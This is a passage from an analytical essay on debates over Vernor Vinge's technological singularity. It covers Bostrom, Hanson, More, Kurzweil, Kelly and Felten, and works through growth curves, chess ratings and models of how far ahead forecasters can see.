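In his second example, Bostrom expected economic rationality to make some of the behaviour of agents predictable if several independent ones competed after the singularity. A company that keeps selling below cost will run out of money whether or not outsiders understand its managers, and competitors of any intelligence would face the same pressure. But Bostrom suspected there might be only one agent, in which case competition would not constrain it.

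Bostrom's most ambitious prediction concerned the values of the first superintelligence. People would either build it or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. Its technology would then let it reshape the world to fit those values. To predict the outcome, a forecaster would have to work out which values the most influential people were likely to hold when the machine was built. Under what Bostrom called the *track hypothesis*, each plausible set of values leads to its own end state, and once events are on one of these tracks, they follow it to the end.

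The track hypothesis turns a question about superhuman minds into a question about people, which is easier to study. But it works only if the builders give the machine the values they intend and the machine keeps them. Bostrom thought that only a serious mistake would produce unintended values, and that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. He could imagine a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, and found it implausible only that somebody would choose to build it.

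Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager who hoped to build a superhuman AI, took the opposite view in his comment. He called programming an AI with arbitrary goals a "hideously bad idea" and expected superintelligent machines to work out for themselves what was truly good. If he was right, knowing the builders' values would help a forecaster very little. He admitted that if morality depends on the observer, he could be "suicidally wrong". Bostrom's prediction therefore depended on the unsettled question of where a machine's goals come from.

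Even a forecaster who knew which values would win might not know what the world would look like. Bostrom asked which arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure, and what it would feel like to be part of it. He accepted that posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us in this respect as we are to goldfish, but he thought people could still usefully predict many aspects of posthumans' behaviour. Other writers later developed this idea.

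### Goldfish and general minds

Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected that this puts all minds on a single scale, where no creature can understand anything much higher up. He thought goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People have general language, which lets them express and reason about a huge range of ideas. Even a very stupid computer program can use almost any explanation that is detailed enough. Hanson concluded that people could understand the general nature of minds much more capable than their own.

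Hanson had made a similar argument on the list that July. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) wrote that computer science, neuroscience and related fields already have the concepts to describe "a zoo of possible minds". If posthumans were beyond our understanding, those concepts would have to miss everything important, and nobody could ever explain the missing ones to us. He saw little reason to believe this. Individuals can handle only so much complexity, but groups already manage systems that no member fully understands. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually into a "fog of possibilities", as it does in any forecast, rather than end at a sharp wall.

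Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, reached the same conclusion from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. An old computer therefore differs from a new one only in speed and memory, while a wristwatch is not a universal computer at all. Sullivan thought people were on the computer's side of this divide, and that believing in another divide above us was purely a matter of faith.

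Being able to carry out any computation helps less with prediction than Hanson's argument suggests. Someone with a pencil and enough paper can carry out a machine's program by hand. But if the machine takes a million steps per second and the person takes one, following a single second of the machine's work takes about eleven and a half days, which is too late to predict what the machine will do. A person who has followed every step may also have no idea why the result works. His argument needs explanations far shorter than the processes they explain. Scientists have found many, such as the few laws that describe the planets' orbits, but nobody knows whether every mind has such an explanation.

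Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only intuitions, several of which depended on an analogy between superhuman minds and large networks of computers. He also said he had found a view like Hanson's more and more plausible over the previous five or ten years. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no greater than a human intellect. It would make decisions using the results of an enormous amount of unconscious processing and seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

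People could probably talk to such a creature and understand what it wanted. Its decisions would still surprise them, because it would base them on more information than anyone could review. Vinge had therefore changed his view more about whether people could understand a superhuman than about whether they could predict one.

### Unequal odds, physical limits and insects

The physicist Michael Nielsen began with what it means to predict something. Few predictions are certain, so he counted an event as predictable to some degree if people have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions of this kind about a world dominated by AI.

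Nielsen's definition is too weak in one way, because anyone can write down unequal probabilities, and they matter only if they do better than a crude guess. One common measure is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. A forecaster who always says 90 percent averages 0.17 if right four times in five, but 0.41 if right only half the time, which is worse than always saying 50 percent. Nielsen showed that useful predictions about the world after the singularity are possible in principle, but not that anybody could make them well.

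Mitchell Porter, one of the thirteen commenters, made the same point as a joke. He told the list that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin, and that he could now confirm, among other things, that superintelligences would be incomprehensible to humans.

Nielsen's best evidence concerned limits that would apply to any mind. Special relativity implies that faster-than-light signals could be sent into the past, which gives physicists a strong reason to think such signals are impossible. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, which shows that people can discover limits on future technology without discovering new physics or designing the technology.

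Computer science also sets limits. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of a circuit so large that people can only describe it in compressed form. He wrote that researchers had proved that neither ordinary nor quantum computers could solve it efficiently. But the proof covers only ordinary computers that follow fixed rules. Researchers widely expect the same to be true of quantum computers, but no one has proved it.

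Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that even a superhuman mind could not reach. This contradicted a claim Vinge remembered writing, perhaps as a line for one of his characters, that after the singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. The limits rule out some futures but leave an enormous number open. We can infer from them that a superintelligence could not send messages into the past, but not whether it would keep the peace or leave people any land. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast in the present world.

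Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, argued that people might predict some simple things about posthumans, even if posthumans are to us as we are to insects. Insects have a working model of the world built into their behaviour, even if they understand nothing. Butterflies flee from large animals, including people with nets, and lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside people for a very long time. Insects do reasonably well at predicting the few aspects of human behaviour that their models cover.

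Finney's example refutes the claim that nothing is predictable, but it is not very reassuring. A butterfly can dodge a hand but cannot foresee that a farmer will plough up its meadow next spring, which matters far more to its survival. Insects also acquired their useful reactions through many generations of natural selection, and people have had no such experience with superhuman minds.

### More's Surge

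Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, was more interested in how fast things would happen than in what people could know. He rejected two assumptions he found in Vinge's essay. One was that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI. More noted that the world already had plenty of human-level intelligence in its people, whose research had not yet produced anything smarter. He thought faster thinking would not make a major difference without better ideas about intelligence.

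The other assumption was that everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks of the first superintelligence. More replied that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity seemed to improve, because they first had to reorganise their work. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", concluding that even if superintelligence appeared discontinuously, "the effects on the world will be continuous".

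More therefore allowed for a jump in machine intelligence but denied that economic output or the way institutions work would jump too. These positions are compatible because a sudden change can have gradual effects.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point mathematically. He wrote that a "simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that in practice there is always resistance. Take a quantity x that starts at 1 and obeys

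$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2 - 0.001x^3$$

Without the last term, x would follow the hyperbola 1/(1 − t) and become infinite at t = 1. The last term represents resistance, which is negligible while x is small but stops growth at x = 1,000. Benford is right that the infinity disappears, but x still passes 500 at about t = 1.005, just after the hyperbola would have become infinite. Resistance can therefore remove a singularity from a formula and still leave the change abrupt. How abrupt it is depends on how strong the resistance is and how early it begins to matter.

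Vinge agreed with Benford that nothing would become infinite, but disagreed that superhumans would depend on ordinary people for physical power. He thought they would soon have their own infrastructure. This is also the best answer to More, because slow institutions can hold back a superintelligence only as long as it needs them. More had partly conceded this, since he expected physical change to take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics appeared first. Neither he nor Vinge estimated how long the dependence would last.

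A Surge would give people more time to notice what was happening and adjust their forecasts, but they might still not be able to see where the change was leading. Von Foerster, for example, did not foresee the slowdown in population growth, although it happened gradually.

### From what people can know to how soon

Once the open discussion began, Hanson moved towards More's subject. On 7 September, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, although Vinge still liked to use the word. The central issue was now timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants spent a billion years improving their technology, they might create a world we could hardly imagine. Vinge's radical claim was that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

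This argument attributes much of the limit on prediction to the speed of progress rather than to limits on human knowledge. Very fast progress would reduce how far ahead forecasters could see even if humans could understand every mind involved, as with Vinge's weakly superhuman minds. If Hanson was right, Vinge needed evidence that progress would become that fast.

Vinge had again offered the comparison with natural selection. Hanson took it to mean that progress speeds up when the processors producing it get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly for a hundred thousand years, until about a century earlier, although human brains ran no faster. He added that computers had since become enormously faster, yet the rate of progress had hardly changed.

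Finney replied that computers might make little difference until they passed some threshold, and that in 1998 there might still be too little computing power to matter. This is a reasonable answer to the second objection, but it also means that the evidence available in 1998 could not support Vinge. Hanson accepted that total computing power might be what counted. He estimated that even then, growth might mean doubling about every two years, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. That is about 41 percent a year, which is extremely fast for an economy but would still give people years to watch events unfold.

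### What Vinge conceded and what he kept

| Question | Vinge in 1993 | Vinge in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Does anything become infinite? | An "exponential runaway" | No, and the name's greatest weakness is probably that it implies this |
| What can people know about the world afterwards? | An "opaque wall" and "the unknowable" | Progress will be "qualitatively less understandable"; his intuition still favours strong unknowability |
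| How fast will the change be? | Perhaps "in the blink of an eye" | A very hard takeoff is the most likely outcome |
| Could it fail to happen? | Yes, if hardware stalls or machines cannot think | Yes, and this is the second most likely outcome |

Vinge called the mild claim, that progress will be less understandable than in the past, "still very credible", but he supported the strong claim, that it will be unknowable, only by intuition. If the mild claim is true, forecasters should expect larger errors but keep working, whereas the strong claim would mean they should stop.

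Vinge also still expected a sudden change, although he told More that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and hoped for one. He ranked a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" as most likely, by which he meant superhuman intelligence arising from large numbers of small, connected processors. His second possibility was that people would fail to manage the complexity of software, and there would be no singularity. Two gentler possibilities shared third place. In one, people would use technology to increase their own intelligence. In the other, called Metaman, people and machines would gradually merge into a kind of global organism. Vinge gave no probabilities and said it was foolish to bet. With at least four possibilities listed, he may have thought even the most likely one had well under a 50 percent chance.

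### Whether the idea could be tested

Vinge introduced his ranking by saying that his two claims did not specify "at all" what the post-human world would be like. Hanson gave up the same day. He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to analyse, but now thought Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come, but did not make them part of the concept, and Hanson thought he was unwilling to defend them. This was a little harsh, since Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, had already passed on Vinge's warning that university work might make his answers slow or brief.

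Hanson also complained about the other participants, saying he had asked about Vinge's version of the singularity precisely to avoid an "elephant that becomes all things to all people". Another member answered that he himself was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity", because the group had access to facts about Earth but not about Vinge's mind. Participants had drawn analogies to goldfish, insects and natural selection without settling the question. Yudkowsky (1998) thought there were only two ways to argue about the subject. People could discuss how a specific AI would develop, which was an argument about real things, or they could exchange analogies, which would never settle anything.

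Vinge had offered some tests in his replies. To imagine a future without a singularity, he invented "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a joking variation on the rule that the number of components on a chip doubles every two years or so. Under this rule, the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of the hardware adds the same fixed amount, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in what computers can do. Thirty doublings would make the hardware about a billion times more powerful but the software only thirty units better.

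Vinge thought the way people built large systems would show which future was coming. If programmers kept designing every detail, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable, more biological methods, the singularity was likely, and within ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in terms used for animals. This was a good guess, since AI researchers widely adopted neural networks in the 2010s. These networks are loosely inspired by the brain, and developers train them on examples instead of programming them rule by rule. Vinge's other signs of a coming singularity were persistent technological unemployment and an end to the shortage of scientists and engineers at leading research organisations.

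All of these are signs that superhuman intelligence is approaching, so they bear on Vinge's first claim. He gave no test for his second claim. One possible test would be to compare how far ahead people can reliably forecast similar questions before and after superhuman minds appear. Without such a test, nobody could say how much less understandable progress would have to become for Vinge to be right, so Hanson's complaint stands.

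### Why Vinge preferred "singularity" to "horizon"

Some participants thought "horizon" was a better name than "singularity". Alexander Chislenko and Michael Lorrey both described a limit that depends on the observer and moves as the observer advances. Lorrey concluded that nobody would ever reach the singularity. Another member, den Otter, replied that the first superintelligence would appear on some particular date (quoted in Legg, 1998). Both claims can be true, because a superintelligence can be created on a particular date even if the limit on what observers can foresee keeps moving ahead of them.

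On 19 September, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would "more properly" see the singularity as a horizon, but he still preferred the word "singularity". People had adapted to earlier technological horizons because the human mind is flexible, but he thought the coming change would probably be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human. People who had enhanced themselves might adapt to it easily. His argument depends on the possibility of a similar gap between humans and greater minds, which Hanson and Sullivan had questioned.

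Vinge's other reason was that "horizon" suggests a traveller who remains the same person throughout. He imagined networks in which some processes were as intelligent as people and could merge, split and dissolve. He attached to his replies a short essay describing this world, which he had written for a 1996 science-fiction convention. He introduced it as one "possible flavor of unknowability", adding "sic" and a smiley after the phrase. The essay compares future minds to bacteria, which exchange genes across a vast range of types, and to companies, which can combine or break up without losing their knowledge.

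This is a more concrete reason to distrust old models than the goldfish analogy. Elections, wages and criminal law all depend on counting people and recognising the same person a year later. But Sullivan pointed out that companies already merge, split and make things that no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747. If human beings dissolved into a "soup of thinking abilities", he wrote, an economist might observe only a modest rise in national output. Models of output could therefore keep working even if models that depend on individual people failed.

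Vinge also compared the change to an embryo growing into a child. The child includes the embryo, and one could call it merely an enhanced embryo, but he thought the change was too great for the word "horizon". Yet each stage of an embryo's growth develops out of the one before, and a doctor who examines a four-cell embryo can say roughly when the child will be born.

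## The objection that accelerating change is continuous, 2001 to 2018

Many critics think technology must develop without gaps, as the embryo in Vinge's comparison does when it becomes a child. Older computers help engineers design each new one, and every discovery depends on earlier discoveries. Progress may accelerate, but if it follows an exponential curve, every stretch of the curve has the same shape. On this view, a real singularity would require an event with no prior cause, and the history of technology contains none.

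Some definitions of the singularity invite this objection. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, which takes the idea seriously, defines it as a "radical discontinuity" in the history of humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), a critic, describes it as a "fundamental discontinuity" beyond which people's fate depends largely on how they interact with artificial agents. If their fate depends on how they behave, cause and effect must still operate, so the discontinuity can only be a jump in some quantity or a loss of predictability.

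Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur who had published a hypertext edition of one of Vinge's novels, wrote in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004) that "the path is continuous", and that nobody could name the second when language capable of Shakespeare arose. He also used language as his example of a singularity, because no amount of explanation would have given our pre-verbal ancestors an idea of poetry. Templeton therefore accepted both that the change is continuous and that people before it cannot foresee what follows, and objected only to the word "singularity".

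### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone else to turn the singularity into a claim about growth curves. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that people misjudge the future because they expect progress to continue at its present rate. He thought the rate keeps rising because engineers use each generation's best tools to build the next. He expected the twenty-first century to produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

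Ordinary exponential growth is enough to produce this startling figure. If the rate of progress doubles every nine and a half years, a century's progress adds up to about 20,000 years at the starting rate. Kurzweil also claimed that the rate of exponential growth was itself growing exponentially. If r₀ is the growth rate at the start and a is the rate at which it rises, a quantity that starts at 1 then follows

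$$x(t) = \exp\left[\frac{r_0}{a}\left(e^{at} - 1\right)\right]$$

This curve, a double exponential, eventually rises faster than any ordinary exponential, and its doubling time keeps shrinking. But it is finite at every date, so even the strongest form of Kurzweil's law contains no finite-time singularity.

In the first chapter of his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would "still be finite" but so extreme that, to "unenhanced biological humanity", they would appear to rupture the fabric of history. He also thought progress was reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive.

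An exponential curve has no knee, meaning no point where growth suddenly takes off. Suppose someone plots one with a ten-year doubling time from 1900 to 2000, scaled so that the last value reaches the top of the page. The curve stays in the bottom eighth of the page until 1970 and then seems to take off. If the graph is rescaled to end in 2050, the curve stays in the bottom eighth until 2020, and the take-off of the 1970s disappears into the flat part. The apparent knee is always about thirty years before the end of the graph.

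### Kelly's mirage and Kurzweil's reply

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made this objection the centre of his criticism in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium). He argued that anyone who looks back along an exponential curve will think it is about to shoot up to infinity, and he called the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us". In his view, people would have thought it was near when the first cities appeared or when radio was new, and they will still think so in a thousand years.

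For exponential growth, this is correct. Kelly's other evidence was a chart of Kurzweil's called "Countdown to Singularity", on which landmarks in biological and technological evolution fall along a straight line. The journalist Kevin Drum had extended the line to the present, which made the singularity appear to be happening already. Kelly took the line to represent exponential growth, and concluded that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found a singularity in 1800. (Franklin had died ten years earlier.)

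Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". An exponential is a straight line on a graph with ordinary dates along the bottom and a logarithmic scale up the side. Kurzweil's chart had logarithmic scales on both axes, and the bottom one measured years before the present. On that scale, one year ago, a tenth of a year ago and a hundredth of a year ago are equally spaced, so the line can continue forever without reaching the present.

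The two kinds of graph show different kinds of growth. A straight line on Kurzweil's chart means, roughly, that the wait for the next landmark is a fixed share of the time left before the chart's zero date, so growth is hyperbolic. Suppose the share is a tenth and the true zero date is 2000. After a landmark in 1700, with 300 years left, the next would come 30 years later. Franklin would have counted back from 1800, with only 100 years left after 1700, so a straight line would have required a wait of 10 years. Because the actual wait was 30 years, his line would have bent at its recent end, and he could not have drawn the same chart from the same events.

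But someone has to choose the landmarks, and people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Franklin's list would probably have included many eighteenth-century events that nobody counts now, and these could have straightened his line. Kelly's conclusion about the chart may therefore be right, but because of how people choose landmarks rather than the mathematics of exponentials.

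Chislenko had described a similar bias in the 1998 debate. People watched population explode until it slowed, then energy use, then the expansion into space, then computing power. He thought people always pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak, so that all of history looks like preparation for its explosion. He remembered calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

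Kurzweil conceded Kelly's main point, agreeing that exponential growth is "smooth and continuous" and that the singularity is "not a discrete event". A few months earlier, *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) had similarly defined it as "a future period" of extremely fast change. He said the metaphor referred to a black hole's event horizon, not to infinity. He said seeing past the horizon would be difficult, but people could still reason about what lay beyond it, as physicists do about the inside of a black hole.

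Kelly and Kurzweil were discussing only one version of the idea. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, listed Kurzweil's book among examples of a soft takeoff, a transition that takes years, and people might never agree on when it began or ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. Brian Atkins, answering Templeton in 2004, had imagined people looking back on "the period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". No such period occurred in 2018, and it would not have broken causation if it had.

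### Felten's chess ratings

In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten began a series of sceptical posts on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The first, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, argued that a literal singularity would require machine intelligence to grow faster than any exponential. He thought virtually nothing in nature or society grows that way, and that even growth faster than exponential need not reach infinity. Kurzweil's double exponential, for example, never reaches infinity in finite time.

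The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment. World population growth had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1, and he wrote that almost every measure of human output had accelerated similarly over the long run. The doomsday equation, which fitted two thousand years of population estimates fairly well, supports him. Christiano expected growth to eventually slow, but he asked whether it might first reach 10 or 100 percent a year. At 100 percent, the economy would double every year, and he thought most people would call that a singularity even though nothing would be infinite.

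Felten's better argument is in the second post on Princeton CITP's blog, and it concerns what exponential growth produces. For more than thirty years, computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially. Over the same period, the Elo ratings of the best chess programs rose in nearly a straight line. Elo is the standard measure of chess skill, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to win about 64 percent of the time. If designing better machines is like playing better chess, each increase in a machine's intelligence will help less than the one before. Felten supposed that the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence I:

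$$\frac{dI}{dt} \propto \log I$$

Intelligence then grows roughly as t log t. Between year 100 and year 200, it would rise by a factor of about 2.3, compared with a factor of 2 for linear growth from zero. The feedback that Good described would still operate, but it would not cause an explosion.

In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, the novelist Ramez Naam made the related argument that exponentially more computing power yields only roughly linear progress on a large class of problems. He added that drug development has been getting exponentially slower. Vinge's own "Murphy's Counterpoint" of 1998 follows the same logarithmic rule, so he and these critics agreed about what would prevent a singularity, but they disagreed about which side had to prove its case. Vinge had seen no reason why smarter machines would not produce a runaway,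 while Felten wanted believers to explain why they would. Felten thought it "very plausible" that machine design resembles chess, but accepted that nobody could be sure.

Some of his readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality, according to Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). The Elo formula gives them some support. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so if a rating rises by the same number of points each year, the odds grow exponentially. More recently, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, made the same objection to measures of AI as a whole. One index of AI capability rises in a shallow straight line, while a graph of the length of task that models can complete curves upwards, although both describe the same models.

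A change of scale can turn a straight line into an exponential or remove an infinity. For example, if a chess program's rating rose to infinity by some date, its chance of beating a given opponent would rise only to 100 percent. But no smooth change of scale can make a continuous curve jump. The critics' claim that progress is merely exponential or linear therefore depends on the choice of measure, but their claim that it is continuous does not.

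### Thresholds on a smooth curve

An exponential has no special point of its own, but it can acquire one when compared with something fixed. Kurzweil gave an example in his reply to Kelly. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million to 20 million, and the effect on the world was far greater. Both doublings look the same on a logarithmic graph, but the second mattered more because the number of people who might use a network is roughly fixed, and 10 million is a noticeable share of it.

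For Vinge, the fixed level is human intelligence. *The Singularity is Nonsense* objects that machines cannot cross this level at a definite moment, since people's abilities vary and machines are far ahead of us at some tasks and far behind at others. This is a good reason to expect the crossing to take years, but a weaker reason to expect little to change. Kurzweil noted that a few small genetic changes, which he estimated at a few tens of thousands of bytes, separate people from their primate ancestors. The main results were a bigger skull, a larger cerebral cortex and a more useful thumb. None of those steps broke the chain of cause and effect, yet they led to a species that could build technology.

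Felten provided the clearest model of a threshold, although he meant it as further evidence against an explosion. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he considered tasks such as recognising faces, where the answer is either right or wrong. People's error rate stays constant. The machine's falls exponentially and drops below the human rate at a time he called t*. If a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W, the average value of a decision is

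$$V(t) = R - e(t)\,(R - W)$$

where e(t) is the error rate of whichever is better at that moment, the person or the machine.

Suppose a right answer is worth a dollar, a wrong one is worth nothing, and people are wrong 8 percent of the time. The machine's error rate halves every year. During the three years it takes to fall from 64 percent to 8 percent, people keep making the decisions, so the average decision stays worth 92 cents. One year after t*, the average decision is worth 96 cents, and in the next two years it rises to 98 and then 99. Half of the eventual 8-cent gain per decision therefore comes in the first year after the machine overtakes people.

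Felten wrote that over a long period this looks like a sudden step, and that the benefit is limited because no decision can be worth more than R. He acknowledged that better answers might also make other tasks easier, which would add to the benefit. One reader asked whether such a step is itself a singularity. It is one in the broad mathematical sense that Vinge used, because the slope of the value jumps at t*, as at the bottom of a V, even though the value itself does not.

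However, anyone who kept a record of the machine's errors could have forecast the value of t* years in advance, so a step like this would not be enough to prove Vinge right.

### Causes that nobody can follow

The argument from cause and effect does not refute Vinge, because the weather and the double pendulum show that people cannot foresee everything that has a cause. In the early 1960s, the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that a small set of equations for moving air showed the same sensitivity to tiny differences.

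Suppose, for illustration, that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and that the forecast begins with an error of 1 percent. The error reaches 50 percent when

$$1\% \times 2^{t/2} = 50\%, \qquad t = 2\log_2 50 \approx 11.3 \text{ days}$$

Measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately would extend a forecast by only 6.6 days if errors grew at a steady rate. In practice, small disturbances grow faster than large ones, and all errors eventually level off. Even so, after a couple of weeks the forecast is no better than the seasonal average, although each hour's weather follows from the weather of the hour before.

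The argument therefore does not affect Vinge's position. The weather comparison does help his critics in another way, because the forecasting horizon moves. In this example, forecasters on a Monday can predict the weather up to the Friday of the following week, and on Tuesday they can predict it up to the Saturday, so they never reach the day when the weather becomes unpredictable.

In *The Singularity is Nonsense*, Tim Tyler attributes the limits of prediction to chaos, the growth of small uncertainties into large ones. Some things become unpredictable within seconds and others stay predictable for billions of years, so he sees no reason for prediction to fail at one particular date. People have always lived with such limits and presumably always will. If chaos were the only obstacle to predicting the future, superhuman minds would not create a new kind of limit.

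### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper set out another general limit on prediction in a preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking the idea, which he found in Marx among others, that history follows laws that let people predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover later, so nobody can predict the course of history by those methods either.

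Popper's important premise is that people cannot predict future discoveries, because anyone who could say today exactly what physicists will discover in 2050 would be making the discovery today. He thought this applied to any predictor, including a calculating machine, that tries to work out its own future results. He accepted that some forecasting could still be useful, and that economists, for example, might predict what would happen under given conditions.

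His argument limits what people can know about the content of discoveries much more than what they can know about the results. Felten counted 33 doublings of computer power in roughly fifty years of Moore's law. Engineers used that trend to plan several years ahead without knowing how their colleagues would make the later chips.

Popper's argument also applies to every period. A forecaster in 1850 had no way to know about quantum mechanics, so could not have foreseen the transistor or the hydrogen bomb. If this is all Vinge means by the unknowable, the future has been unknowable for as long as people have made discoveries. Superhuman minds might make discoveries faster, which would reduce how far ahead people can predict, but the limit would be of the same kind.

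Strongly superhuman minds could add something new, however, if people never caught up with their discoveries. Quantum mechanics surprised physicists in 1925, but within a few years they were teaching it to students and could use it in their forecasts. Popper's limit on prediction moves forward because discoveries become available to the people who make the next forecasts. If nobody else could follow the superhuman minds' discoveries, those discoveries would not improve people's forecasts, and the limit might stop moving.

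Superhuman minds could also undermine assumptions that Popper's argument does not affect. Nobody in 1850 knew what science would discover, but people could safely assume that their descendants would want food and shelter and make mistakes in arithmetic. They could not have assumed this about a different kind of mind.

### How far ahead an observer can see

The shape of a growth curve also affects how a prediction horizon moves. As an illustration not taken from any of the writers in the dispute, suppose an observer can forecast well as long as some quantity x changes by no more than a factor of M, and knows nothing useful beyond that. If M = 10, the observer can forecast well until the world has ten times as much x as today. The prediction horizon h is the time x takes to grow by a factor of M.

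For exponential growth with doubling time D,

$$2^{h/D} = M, \qquad h = D\log_2 M$$

The date t does not appear in the answer. With D = 10 years and M = 10, the horizon is always 33 years away, and this is Kelly's mirage in numbers. For hyperbolic growth, where x = C/(T − t),

$$\frac{T-t}{T-t-h} = M, \qquad h = (T-t)\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

If M = 10, the horizon here is always 90 percent of the time remaining. With 30 years left, the observer can see 27 years ahead, and with 3 years left, the observer can see 2.7 years ahead. The horizon shrinks to zero as T approaches.

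Kurzweil's double exponential falls between the two. The middle column of the table assumes that x starts with a doubling time of ten years and that its growth rate doubles every twenty years. The hyperbola starts 30 years before it becomes infinite, and M is 10 throughout.

| Years from the start | Horizon, exponential | Horizon, double exponential | Horizon, hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 years | 22 years | 27 years |
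| 20 | 33 years | 13 years | 9 years |
| 27 | 33 years | 11 years | 2.7 years |
| 100 | 33 years | 1 year | No value after year 30 |

All these curves are smooth, and each value follows from the ones before it, but that does not guarantee foresight, even for people who know exactly which curve they are on. Under exponential growth, observers always have the same amount of warning. Under double exponential growth, they have less and less, but always some. Under hyperbolic growth, they can never see past T, because h stays below T − t however large M is.

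The curves also don't prove that Vinge's wall exists. The hyperbola has a fixed wall at T, but no real quantity can follow the formula that far. Once growth begins to slow, the horizon can move away. If x has a ceiling and is already within a factor of ten of it, an observer with M = 10 can predict its size indefinitely. The calculation also assumes that a tenfold change is equally confusing whether it happens early or late, but Kurzweil's Arpanet example suggests that a tenfold change in something small may hardly matter.

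### Observers who keep up and observers who stay behind

M need not stay constant either. Lorrey based his case on this in 1998, in the exchange that Finney and colleagues published. He expected the approach of the singularity to make people more intelligent, so that they would see further up the curve as it steepened. At every stage, they would think of themselves as human, of those far behind them as little better than animals, and of the superhuman as something still to come. He thought some people alive in 1998 already found internet culture incomprehensible. Chislenko, who called the limit a "Concept Horizon", suspected that most people had already reached it.

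A better mind extends the horizon much more on an exponential curve than on a hyperbola. If M rises from 10 to 100, the exponential horizon doubles from 33 years to 66, while the horizon on a hyperbola with 3 years left moves only from 2.7 years to 2.97. Lorrey's claim that people will never reach the singularity fits exponential growth well, but on a hyperbola, a person would have to alter the curve itself to gain much time.

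His claim also applies only to people who keep up. Lorrey expected those who fell too many generations of software behind to become obsolete, and assured them that there would always be "niches and reservations" for them. Their M would stay fixed while growth sped up, so their horizon would move closer. Kurzweil similarly expected only unenhanced people to see a rupture. Whether the horizon is a real barrier may therefore depend on whether the observer changes along with the world, as Lorrey and Kurzweil both assumed many people would.

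### A wall on a curve and a corner in the road

Kelly's criticism defeats one argument for the singularity, which is that the future becomes unknowable after the date when a graph of exponential progress turns steep. The steep part is always near the end of the graph, so that date moves forward by a year every year. Many popular forecasts made this mistake, and Kurzweil encouraged it by writing about the "knee of the curve".

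Vinge's strongest argument does not depend on a growth curve. People predict one another partly by imagining what they would do in the other person's place, which works because human minds are alike. If agents that people could not imagine in this way began to make the important decisions, the method would fail from then on, whether the economy was growing at 2 percent a year or 200. The limit on foresight would then come from an event, which can have a date. In Dvorsky and Naam's debate, Naam insisted that a singularity means dividing by zero, and that smarter-than-human AI would not do that. Dvorsky replied that nobody was claiming an infinity, and that he meant a "blind spot in our predictive thinking".

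Templeton had a better image for this, a blind corner that is sharp but "not impossibly sharp". The road continues without a gap, yet drivers cannot see round the corner until they reach it. The moving-horizon calculation can include such a corner. Suppose the new agents arrive at a date A, and people can foresee nothing about a given question afterwards. Then the horizon for that question is whichever is nearer, the growth limit or the corner:

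$$h(t) = \min\left(D\log_2 M,\; A - t\right)$$

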